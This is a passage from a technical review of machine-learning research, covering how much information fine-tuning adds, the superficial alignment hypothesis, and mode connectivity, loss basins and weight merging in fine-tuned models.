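Their explanation is that RL has less information to store. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong gives at most one bit per answer, so four answers give at most four bits. An example solution contains many more bits, most of them about wording, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the source of the answers as well as the training method. The RL runs used the model's own answers and the SFT runs used solutions from the dataset, and this difference also has a large effect on how many weights change. Running SFT on the model's own correct answers would help separate the two explanations.

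### Which untrained model?

Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K. They report average scores of 40.3 for the untrained seven-billion-weight model, 50.1 after training 13 numbers and 55.2 after full fine-tuning. By these figures, training 13 numbers gives about two-thirds of the benefit of training all the weights. But in the same results, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%.

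The 88.2% is the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, but the TinyLoRA runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of RL applied directly to pretrained models. All six untrained scores match its results for Qwen2.5-7B, and the fully fine-tuned scores match its results for the same model after RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through SFT, DPO and RL before the TinyLoRA runs, so the increase from 40.3 to 50.1 includes the effect of that earlier training.

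The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists scores of 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on the harder benchmark MATH for the instruction-tuned model, before further training. Morris and colleagues report 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.6% on a 500-problem selection from MATH after training 13 numbers.

| Untrained GSM8K score | Model and source | Apparent gain from 13 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Morris and colleagues | 15 points |
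| 88.2% | Qwen2.5-7B, Zeng and colleagues | 3.6 points |
| 91.6% | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | 0.2 points |

Morris and colleagues don't explain the 76%. It may come from a different prompt or a stricter rule for reading answers, in which case some of the 15-point gain comes from learning to present answers in the expected form. They also list the same score for the untrained three-billion-weight model, so it could be a mix-up. The gain on GSM8K could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 15 points, and the gain in the six-test average is unknown. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent rise in that average comes from two competition sets with only 30 and 40 problems.

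The results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are easier to interpret because Zeng and colleagues didn't train a model of that size, so its baseline can't have come from their results. The untrained model averaged 32.7, and full fine-tuning raised this to 48.0. Training 16 numbers gave 37.1, or 29% of the full gain. Training 252 numbers, an update of about 500 bytes, gave 45.0, or 80% of the gain.

### Qwen and Llama

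TinyLoRA was much less effective on Llama 3 models than on Qwen models. Llama barely improved on its baseline with fewer than five trained numbers, and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. When Morris and colleagues trained 100 numbers in three-billion-weight models, Llama reached 60% and Qwen averaged 74%. They estimate that Qwen models need about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to perform equally well.

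One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen similar problems in pretraining. Its developers removed any training text that shared at least 13 tokens with a test question, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, if those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two texts. This filter would catch close copies but could miss a problem with the same solution in different words. Zeng and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5's pretraining included a lot of synthetic data. They found that the pretrained seven-billion-weight model already checked its work and set subgoals, and that RL changed these behaviours very little.

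Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the model, so that training only has to change its style, for example by making its answers longer. The difference between Qwen and Llama fits this, because a model that is closer to doing the task should need less adjustment. That difference also means that the figure of 13 numbers describes one family of models on one kind of task. It shouldn't be expected to hold for science or creative writing, which Morris and colleagues did not test.

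### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, writing that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". They reasoned that if later training mostly selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without RL. On 300 new prompts, human raters judged the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model trained on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples. It could hold a conversation even though its training set had no dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues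 greatly improved this ability.

Safe behaviour was harder to teach with so few examples. The training set included 13 requests with harmful or toxic content, each paired with an answer that refused at least part of it. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit.

LIMA's success fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. A thousand examples can't teach a model many new facts, but they can still change its internal computation a lot, because training went through them several times and could alter all 65 billion weights. The choice of evaluation also favours the hypothesis, because human raters compared chat answers, where style matters a lot.

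### More examples and better reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked at tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples, with no sign of levelling off after the first few hundred.

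They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The version trained on the LIMA data scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the version trained on GSM8K problems scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the LIMA study's prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the more accurate version only 0.24%. This is a serious problem for any preference-based test of the hypothesis.

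Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes to separate style from reasoning. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would suggest, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more training. Total mistakes also correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 in mathematics) than with formatting errors (0.93). That difference is weak evidence because it comes from only four versions of the model, but the earlier levelling-off of formatting errors is more convincing. Scores on GSM1k, a newer test written to resemble GSM8K, rose similarly, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the result.

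In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues used 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended. They compared the pretrained model with a version they had first trained in multi-step reasoning, and tested both on questions that required combining an event with another fact.

| Model | Before learning the events | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
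|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Trained in reasoning | 27% | 55% | 71% |

They conclude that training in reasoning helps a model to absorb new knowledge. The table supports this only in part. Fine-tuning on the events raised the two models' scores by 25 and 28 points, a difference too small to be clear with 100 questions. Supplying the event in the prompt raised them by 22 and 44 points, so the main benefit of reasoning training was in using information already in the prompt. Both models did learn some new facts from fine-tuning. This contradicts the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, that all knowledge comes from pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues had made the weaker claim that it comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

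### Measuring the shortest program

Arguments like this one were hard to settle without precise definitions. Supporters had pointed variously to small training sets, small updates and effective prompts. Critics had assumed that a model with the knowledge for a task should reach its best score after very little training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed task complexity as a common measure:

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program whose average score on task T is at least δ

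The conditional form, C(T, δ | θ), lets the program use a given model's weights θ without counting their size. The hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch has to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. With a language model, a short prompt and a few lines of code may be enough.

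Experiments give only upper bounds on the complexity, because finding its true value would mean ruling out every shorter program, which no general procedure can do. The unconditional complexity is even harder to estimate in practice, because nobody knows how to write a compact program that solves these tasks without a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore assume it is large.

The researchers built three kinds of program: those containing a prompt, those containing training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and those containing a finished LoRA update. They used the model to compress the text, so a token to which the model gave probability p took −log₂ p bits. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones and LoRA updates for the longest. The program lengths did not account for the software libraries, the computing time or the search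 that produced each program.

Without an added program, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. The best programs of about this length were prompts, and the script that runs a prompt takes 463 bytes by itself, so the compressed prompt probably took only about 80 bytes. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better.

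Vergara-Browne and colleagues base their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues on this. Since the definition includes a target score, a short program can reach a high score even if the last few points require far more information, so both sets of results are compatible with the hypothesis. But the reply also weakens the hypothesis, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to count as superficial. They argue that no principled threshold exists and instead report the whole trade-off between program length and score. A critic who interprets "capabilities" to include the last few points can still reject the original claim.

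### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. For the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3, the best GSM8K score they could reach was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 625 kilobytes. The best score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, took about 3.1 megabytes. For the smaller SmolLM3, reaching the best GSM8K score took 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself.

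After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making pretrained ability easier to reach. However, program length would also fall if post-training had taught the model something new, because a program doesn't need to contain what is already in the weights. The researchers acknowledge that part of the fall may be due to both models' post-training data, which included material for GSM8K and IFEval.

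SmolLM3's scores suggest that later training did more than shorten the programs. Before post-training, its best GSM8K score was 58.4%, even with every weight fine-tuned on a large set of mathematics problems. After post-training, it was 82.8%. A short program that takes the pretrained model to 82.8% may exist, but none of the methods tried found one. Some of the difference may also come from an intermediate stage of training on 3.2 trillion tokens.

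### From a short program to a shallow change

Twenty-six bytes hold about as much text as four or five English words. If an update that small makes a model much better at mathematics, the update can't contain the rules of arithmetic, the meanings of words or a list of answers. The model must get these from its pretrained weights. To that extent, the measurements support the hypothesis that knowledge comes from pretraining.

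An update that takes few bytes to describe can still change a model's behaviour greatly. An instruction to set every weight to zero, for example, can be just as short. The 26 bytes of a TinyLoRA update can specify about 4 × 10⁶² combinations of values. Some would barely affect the model, while others, with very large numbers, would make its answers nonsensical.

A small training set also guarantees a small figure for the information that fine-tuning adds. Anyone with the pretrained model can reproduce the fine-tuned one from the training data, the random seed and the training script, so these together are a program for the new behaviour. LIMA's 750,000 tokens would fill about three megabytes at four bytes each, while a model with 65 billion weights fills about 130 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. The program would be short even if training on those tokens had reorganised the whole network.

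Program length also ignores how much computation the program needs. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level without training on human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so a short program can produce the trained network if it runs for long enough. By standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues regard as plainly wrong. They propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss.

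AlphaZero is not a counterexample to the hypothesis as Vergara-Browne and colleagues define it. Its games have short programs even without a pretrained model, so they don't count as complex tasks. But RL on a language model also combines a simple reward with a great deal of computation. The RL runs on GSM8K used about 90,000 answers to choose 13 numbers. The length of the result doesn't show how much work it took to find, or whether anyone could have found it another way.

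We also can't infer from a short program what the model could do before fine-tuning. A model might perform every step of long multiplication correctly except carrying digits. Repairing that step might take only a tiny change to the weights, and little information, because the rest of the procedure already worked, even if no prompt could have made the original model reliable at long multiplication. Another model might already be able to do the whole procedure and need only a request to show its steps. The programs for the two changes could be equally short, but only the first change would give a model an ability it lacked.

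Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a rival definition based on where the change happens, in which knowledge is superficial only if retraining the model's final output layer is enough to bring it out. Reasoning tasks are not superficial by that standard. They object that useful knowledge needn't be in a form that a single layer can extract, and that retraining this layer gives long programs with low scores. This shows that output-layer training is a poor way to find short programs, but not that program length measures depth, since an update of a few bytes can alter every layer.

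Whether a program adapts the model through a prompt or a weight update is more informative than the program's length. A prompt leaves every weight unchanged, so if an 80-byte prompt takes Olmo 3 from below 30% to 72.2% on GSM8K, the pretrained weights must already be able to do most of the necessary computation. If a weight update of the same size produced the same score, we could not tell from that whether it had activated an existing procedure or completed one that didn't yet work.

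## Loss basins and the paths between fine-tuned models

Two developers who fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same data, but in a different order, end up with different weights, though their models may perform equally well. Mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture shows how the two solutions are related. If every mixture has low loss, the two models lie in the same low-loss region of weight space. If the mixtures have high loss, a loss barrier separates the two models.

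### Paths, barriers and basins

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two trained models, and let L(θ) be the loss on a chosen dataset. A path is a continuous route φ(t) through weight space, with φ(0) = θ_A and φ(1) = θ_B. Researchers call a well-trained model a mode. Two modes have mode connectivity if the loss stays below a chosen threshold along some path between them, straight or curved. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reserves the term for models trained from different random weights, but the same definition works for models that start from the same weights.

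Linear mode connectivity is the stricter case in which the straight line is good enough. The models on that line are

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

for λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as

B = the largest value of L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)]

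over all λ from 0 to 1. The term in square brackets is the loss one would expect from mixing the two models' own losses in the same proportions. At either end the difference is zero, so B is never negative. Two models are linearly connected if B is close to zero and their own losses are similar. Both conditions depend on the dataset, so a pair of models can have a barrier on one task and none on another.

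The word "basin" often means just a region where the loss is low. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, wanted something stricter, because curved low-loss paths seem to join almost any two trained networks, which would put nearly all of them in one basin. They require a basin to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If μ is the average loss over the region, it must also have three properties:

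- Inside the region, the loss of a random point differs from μ by no more than a small amount ε on average.
- Adding random noise of length about δ to points on the edge raises the average loss to at least μ + 2ε.
- Extending a line between two points of the region past the edge, by a distance of about δ, raises the average loss by at least as much.

### A loss shaped like a ring

A model with only two weights, x and y, shows how curved and straight connections differ. Let its loss be

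L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

The loss is zero on the circle of radius 1 and positive everywhere else. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are mode connected because either half of the circle joins them at zero loss. The straight line between them has a barrier of 1 because it passes through the centre, where the loss is 1.

If two points on the circle are 20 degrees apart, their midpoint is cos 10°, or about 0.985, from the centre, and its loss is about 0.0009. The barrier is more than a thousand times lower than before, although the set of perfect solutions is the same. The barrier between any two points on the circle at distance d is d⁴/16, so halving the distance makes it sixteen times lower.

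A low barrier may therefore show only that two models are close together. This applies to any smooth loss, not just to rings, because the barrier is at most Md²/8, where d is the distance between the models and M is the strongest downward curvature along the line between them. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights a short way, so two models fine-tuned from the same start may have no barrier between them whatever the wider landscape looks like. A convincing test needs a comparison, either with models that are about as far apart but do have a barrier, or with the loss along the same line beyond the two models.

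### From curved paths to straight lines

Yao and colleagues trace the experimental work to two papers from 2018. Garipov and colleagues joined independently trained image classifiers with simple curves, such as chains of straight segments. Draxler and colleagues began with the straight line between two classifiers and bent it step by step until the loss was low along its whole length. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues found that the straight line itself can have low loss throughout if the two networks are copies that share an early stage of training and then train separately.

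Almost all earlier work on curved paths used image classifiers. Yao and colleagues extended it to an image generator and a small model that matches pictures with captions. They moved one trained network towards another a few layers at a time, retraining after each move to bring the loss back down, but moving all the layers at once failed.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain part of this in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*. They prove that solutions are connected in sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, even when the path must stay within the limits that a particular optimiser places on the weights. For some optimisers, the proof merges neurons that switch on for exactly the same training inputs and push the output in the same direction. If there are P possible patterns of inputs, each solution has at most 2P active neurons after merging. A network with at least 4P neurons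 therefore has room for both solutions at once, and the path can gradually replace one with the other.

Narrow networks don't have this spare room. Zhang and colleagues construct a small example in which two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, both reach zero loss, yet every path between their solutions passes through higher loss. But in GPT-2 pretraining experiments, they found low-loss curved paths between models trained with these optimisers, although the straight path had a large loss barrier.

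### Image models fine-tuned from the same start

Neyshabur and colleagues gave the standard evidence that fine-tuned models can share a basin. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it separately on four datasets of 50,000 training images each. One was CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. The other three were photographs, clip art and quick drawings from DomainNet, which covers 345 kinds of object in several styles. For comparison, they also trained the same network on each dataset from random weights.

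They found no barrier between two fine-tuned models on any of the four datasets, and clear barriers between two models trained from scratch. Some mixtures of the fine-tuned models were slightly better than both originals. Giving the two from-scratch runs identical random starting weights lowered their barriers only slightly. This fits Frankle and colleagues' finding that networks need to share some training before they separate.

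Neyshabur and colleagues also tested mixtures of models fine-tuned on different DomainNet styles, such as clip art and photographs. Accuracy rose in the middle of the straight line between two models. They conclude that all these fine-tuned models lie in the same basin.

The fine-tuned models were also closer together than the models trained from scratch. The table gives the straight-line distances between their weights.

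| Target dataset | Between two fine-tuned models | Between two models trained from scratch | From a fine-tuned model to the pretrained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |

These distances also roughly show how similar the two weight updates were. If both photograph models were 165 from the pretrained weights and 193 from each other, the cosine between their updates was about 0.3, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. For the X-ray models it was about 0.6. In both cases, then, the two runs moved the weights in different directions.

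Neyshabur and colleagues compared the models' internal features using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same images. On the X-rays, two fine-tuned models scored between 0.41 and 0.82 in the first four of the five parts of the network measured, but 0.16 in the last. Two models trained from scratch scored below 0.01 in the first four and 0.04 in the last. The fine-tuned models had therefore kept many features in common, and there was no loss barrier between the models even though their later features had diverged considerably.

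Neyshabur and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models make similar mistakes, but this evidence is weaker. On clip art, there were 1,203 test images that only one of two fine-tuned models got right, compared with 1,631 for two models trained from scratch. But the from-scratch models made many more mistakes overall. On average, each fine-tuned model was right on about 16% of the images the other got wrong, compared with 13% for the from-scratch models, so the fine-tuned models shared a smaller proportion of their mistakes. On the X-rays, the corresponding averages were 19% and 22%, so the fine-tuned models shared a slightly larger proportion.

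Pretraining also has benefits beyond shared features. In another experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them. As the blocks became smaller, pretraining improved accuracy less on photographs and clip art, as one would expect if the fine-tuned network had been reusing features such as shapes. But even when they shuffled single pixels, a pretrained network learned much faster. They attribute the faster learning to low-level statistics, such as the overall distribution of pixel values, which shuffling doesn't change.

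They also fine-tuned from earlier points in pretraining. Accuracy on drawings stopped improving after about 10 pretraining passes over ImageNet, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about 60. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that a network enters its final basin at some point during pretraining, and that fine-tuning from any later point stays inside it.

These results are all empirical. The paper formally defines a basin but does not prove that models fine-tuned from the same start must share one. Some text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model end up in separate basins. The paper's experiments covered only one kind of network, fine-tuned on tasks with at most a few hundred classes.

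### Distance as an explanation

On the three DomainNet datasets, the models trained from scratch were about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones. In the ring example, quadrupling the distance makes the barrier 256 times as high. These comparisons therefore can't show whether fine-tuned models lack a barrier because they share a special region or just because they are close together.

The chest X-rays are a better test. The from-scratch models were only 28% further apart than the fine-tuned ones, but there was still a clear barrier between them. The fine-tuned models had also moved about a fifth further from their own starting weights than the from-scratch models had, so short distances can't easily explain the whole difference. The comparison isn't perfect because the loss may be more sharply curved around models trained from scratch.

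In a second test, Neyshabur and colleagues extended the line past the two fine-tuned models, on each side by up to the distance between them. On the DomainNet datasets, they found that both models were close to the edge of the basin, with performance getting worse beyond them. Moving the weights this far along the line can therefore do harm, so the lack of harm between the models is good evidence that they lie on either side of a low-loss region.

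They estimated ε at between 0.0034 and 0.0054 from these extended lines, so the test error inside each basin varied by about half a percentage point or less on average. But a line through two models covers only one direction in a space with millions of dimensions, so the estimates are better evidence that each pair is connected than that a whole convex region surrounds them.

### Why connected models can be averaged

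The definition of the barrier gives a direct guarantee about averages. At λ = 0.5, it implies that

L((θ_A + θ_B)/2) ≤ (L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))/2 + B

If B is close to zero, the averaged model performs about as well as the two original models do on average, or better. Developers can then combine two training runs into a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. An ensemble, which averages the models' outputs instead of their weights, has to run every model on every input.

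An averaged model can also be better than both of the models it came from. Suppose the loss near the best weights θ* is a simple bowl, L(θ) = |θ − θ*|², and two runs stop at θ* + e₁ and θ* + e₂, where the errors e₁ and e₂ have the same length and are at right angles. The average has error (e₁ + e₂)/2, whose squared length is half that of either original error, so the loss halves. Averaging k such models divides the loss by k. This may be why some of the mixtures in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments beat both original models. In the ring example, however, averaging two opposite solutions gives the worst point inside the circle.

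Even if the loss barrier between every pair of models is low, the average of three or more could have high loss. The average of three, for example, lies in the middle of the triangle they form, not on any of the lines between pairs. This is one reason to define a basin as a convex region.

The loss also has to be low on every task that matters. When Yifei He and colleagues averaged 12 RoBERTa models fine-tuned for different tasks, the result was far less accurate than the separate models. A shared starting point doesn't guarantee a good average on one task either. Merging two RL-trained mathematics models gave a worse model than the one they both started from.

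### Matching neurons without a shared start

Networks trained from different random weights may average poorly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary and has little to do with what the networks have learned. Reordering the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how badly this can affect an average. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and outputs the result if positive, or zero otherwise. Let the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both be 1, and the second's both be −1. The network then outputs x for any input x. Swapping the neurons gives a second network that also outputs x. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every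 input.

Matching methods look for such symmetries and undo them before mixing the weights. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have other symmetries besides the order of neurons. Reordering the attention heads leaves the network's output unchanged. So does multiplying a head's query weights by an invertible matrix and cancelling its effect in the key weights, and the same works for the value and output weights. If the normalisation layers are first rewritten, one can also rotate the network's whole internal state, provided every layer's weights rotate to match.

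Theus and colleagues used reordering and rotation to align pairs of small transformers trained from different random weights. Their simplest method chooses the transformation that makes the two sets of weights most similar. A stronger method starts from that transformation and trains it to lower the loss of mixtures of the two models. Neither method changes what the original models compute.

For two six-layer GPT-2-style models, the loss barrier was 4.35 without matching, 1.57 after matching by weights and 0.41 after the training step. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a barrier of 4.35 multiplies perplexity by about 77, and a barrier of 0.41 multiplies it by about 1.5. When the training step could use reordering but not rotation, the barrier was 1.58. For small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the full method lowered the barrier from 1.69 to zero.

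In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), Li and Shen applied a similar method to much larger public models. They transformed both models instead of one, which adds no new possibilities mathematically but made the search easier. They also trained the matrices inside the attention heads. The table compares barriers from the two studies.

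| Pair of models | Test data | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers (Theus and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2 models (Theus and colleagues) | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformers (Li and Shen) | ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights (Li and Shen) | WikiText | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights (Li and Shen) | WikiText | 8.10 | 1.53 |

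The Pythia figure overstates how well the models are connected. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested on other text from the same collection. This training can improve the mixtures but not the original models, because the transformations leave the originals' behaviour unchanged. A mixture with 10% of one model and 90% of the other had a perplexity below 10, compared with around 13 for both originals and 15.7 for the midpoint. The loss rises by about 0.48 from the best mixture to the midpoint, compared with 0.18 from the original models.

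The matched mixtures also lose a lot of accuracy on other tests. On SciQ, a set of school science questions with four possible answers, the one-billion-weight Pythia model scored 83.9%, the matched mixture 64.4% and the unmatched mixture 35.5%. On the easier part of the ARC science questions, matching raised the score only from 29.1% to 37.2%, far below the original 56.7%.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) had less success in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. When they retrained whole transformers from new random weights and matched them, they found straight-line connections only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or three large text collections, even after trying many orderings of the attention heads. Their matching covered attention heads and feed-forward neurons, whereas Theus and colleagues' results suggest that rotations of the internal state can make a large difference.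 Tran and colleagues point out that proving no connection exists is very hard, because a better matching might always reveal one.

Tran and colleagues also prove that many current language models have fewer symmetries to use, because they mark each word's position by rotating the queries and keys. The matrix inside the query and key weights must be compatible with all those rotations, so for a head with 64 dimensions it has 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096.

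Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model don't have this problem to the same degree. Pretraining sets the order of the neurons and the orientation of the internal state, and a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to change either much. This plausibly explains why fine-tuned models can usually be mixed directly. It also means a barrier between unmatched models is weak evidence that they work differently.

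### How flat the landscape is around a language model

The experiments so far compare pairs of models. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead studied the region of weight space around a single model. They added random noise to all the weights of chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, then tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests.

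They use "basin" in a different sense from Neyshabur and colleagues. A model has a basin of size σ if

S(θ) − average of S(θ + noise) ≤ τ

where S is the benchmark score, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight, and τ is a small tolerance. This definition needs no second model and doesn't require a convex region.

Scores stayed nearly flat as the noise grew, then collapsed. For the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, noise of up to 0.0015 per weight left the scores for general knowledge and mathematics at 76% and 84%. The programming score declined more gradually at first:

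| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 88% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

The flat region was also larger in larger models. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights had almost no flat region, while the region around the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as the one around the 7-billion-weight model. In a separate run with a small GPT-2 model, the flat region widened as pretraining went on.

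Much of this flatness depends on how one measures performance. When Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood the model assigned to the right text, instead of its accuracy, the curve was smooth with no flat floor. A benchmark scores each answer as right or wrong. If noise lowers the probability of the right token from 90% to 40%, and no other token is above 30%, a model that always picks the most likely token still answers correctly, but its loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.92.

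Chen and colleagues argue that the flat region is more than an effect of this threshold. Within it, the noisy models often worded their answers differently but still reached the right result, which suggests that the noise changed the computation and the model could tolerate the change. Even so, a basin in benchmark score is not evidence of a basin in loss. The DomainNet models that Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned had no barrier in either accuracy or loss.

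Random noise also misses the few most damaging directions. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction instead of choosing one at random, even the smallest step they tested ruined the score. Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these extremes, and how much it damages older abilities depends on the data and training settings.

In their experiments, random noise of 0.003 per weight moves a model with seven billion weights a total distance of about 251. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a chosen direction, and the distance can be much smaller. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, moved it only 3.14, and the official pretrained and instruction-tuned versions are 26 apart. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that common forms of fine-tuning stay inside the basin, although a reasoning model in the same comparison had moved 359 from its starting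 point, which put it outside the basin.

But random noise spreads across billions of directions. Noise of this size typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. The Alpaca run moved it about a thousand times as far along the run's own direction. A model can therefore keep working despite a large amount of random noise, and still change its behaviour when fine-tuning moves it a much shorter distance overall.

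The theoretical guarantee in the paper has the same limit. Chen and colleagues consider a version of the model that adds fresh noise to its weights before use, and show that fine-tuning can lower its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most

|Δ| / (√(2π) · σ)

where |Δ| is the length of the weight update. With σ = 0.003, this limit reaches 1 when the update has a length of only 0.0075, and beyond that it guarantees nothing. The Alpaca update was more than 400 times as long.

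An experiment that widened the flat region gives better evidence that the region matters for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained two GPT-2 models with 127 million weights, one in the ordinary way and one with random noise added to the weights at every step. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca and measured the loss on the kind of web text used in pretraining. This loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49 in the ordinary model and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the one trained with noise. The two models learned the new task at nearly the same rate, so learning less does not explain why the model trained with noise forgot less.

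## Whether models in the same basin work in the same way

A straight line of low loss between two models shows that mixtures of their weights do well on the data used for the test. The two models may still reach their answers in different ways. One image classifier might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. Both would do well on ordinary photographs, and the difference would show only on unusual ones, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach.

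### Text classifiers in separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such differences among 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the new output layer.

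Juneja and colleagues tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The cat scared the dog", but a model that relies on word overlap will wrongly judge that it does, because the two sentences contain the same words. They took the five models that did best on pairs of this kind and the five that did worst, and measured the loss of their mixtures on ordinary MNLI sentences. Models within each group were well connected, but there were loss barriers between the groups.

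Extending this to all 100 models required a measure of how well each pair was connected. The ordinary barrier compares mixtures only with the two end models, so it can miss a ridge between them. Suppose the loss is 0.4 at both ends of the line, falls to 0.2 a quarter of the way in from each end, and rises to 0.4 again in the middle. The barrier is zero, but a ridge 0.2 high separates two valleys. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap:

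CG(θ_A, θ_B) = the largest barrier between any two points on the straight line from θ_A to θ_B

In the example, the gap is 0.2. They define a basin as a convex region in which the loss of any weighted average of points is at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses. Every pair of models in a basin therefore has a convexity gap of at most ε. But models with small pairwise gaps don't always share a basin, because a mixture of three models can have high loss even when every pair is well connected.

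They then used spectral clustering, which divides the models so that gaps tend to be small within groups and large between them. On MNLI, it separated 12 models from the rest. They repeated the procedure with 100 models fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| Task | Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
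| MNLI | Ordinary sentences, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS word-overlap pairs, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
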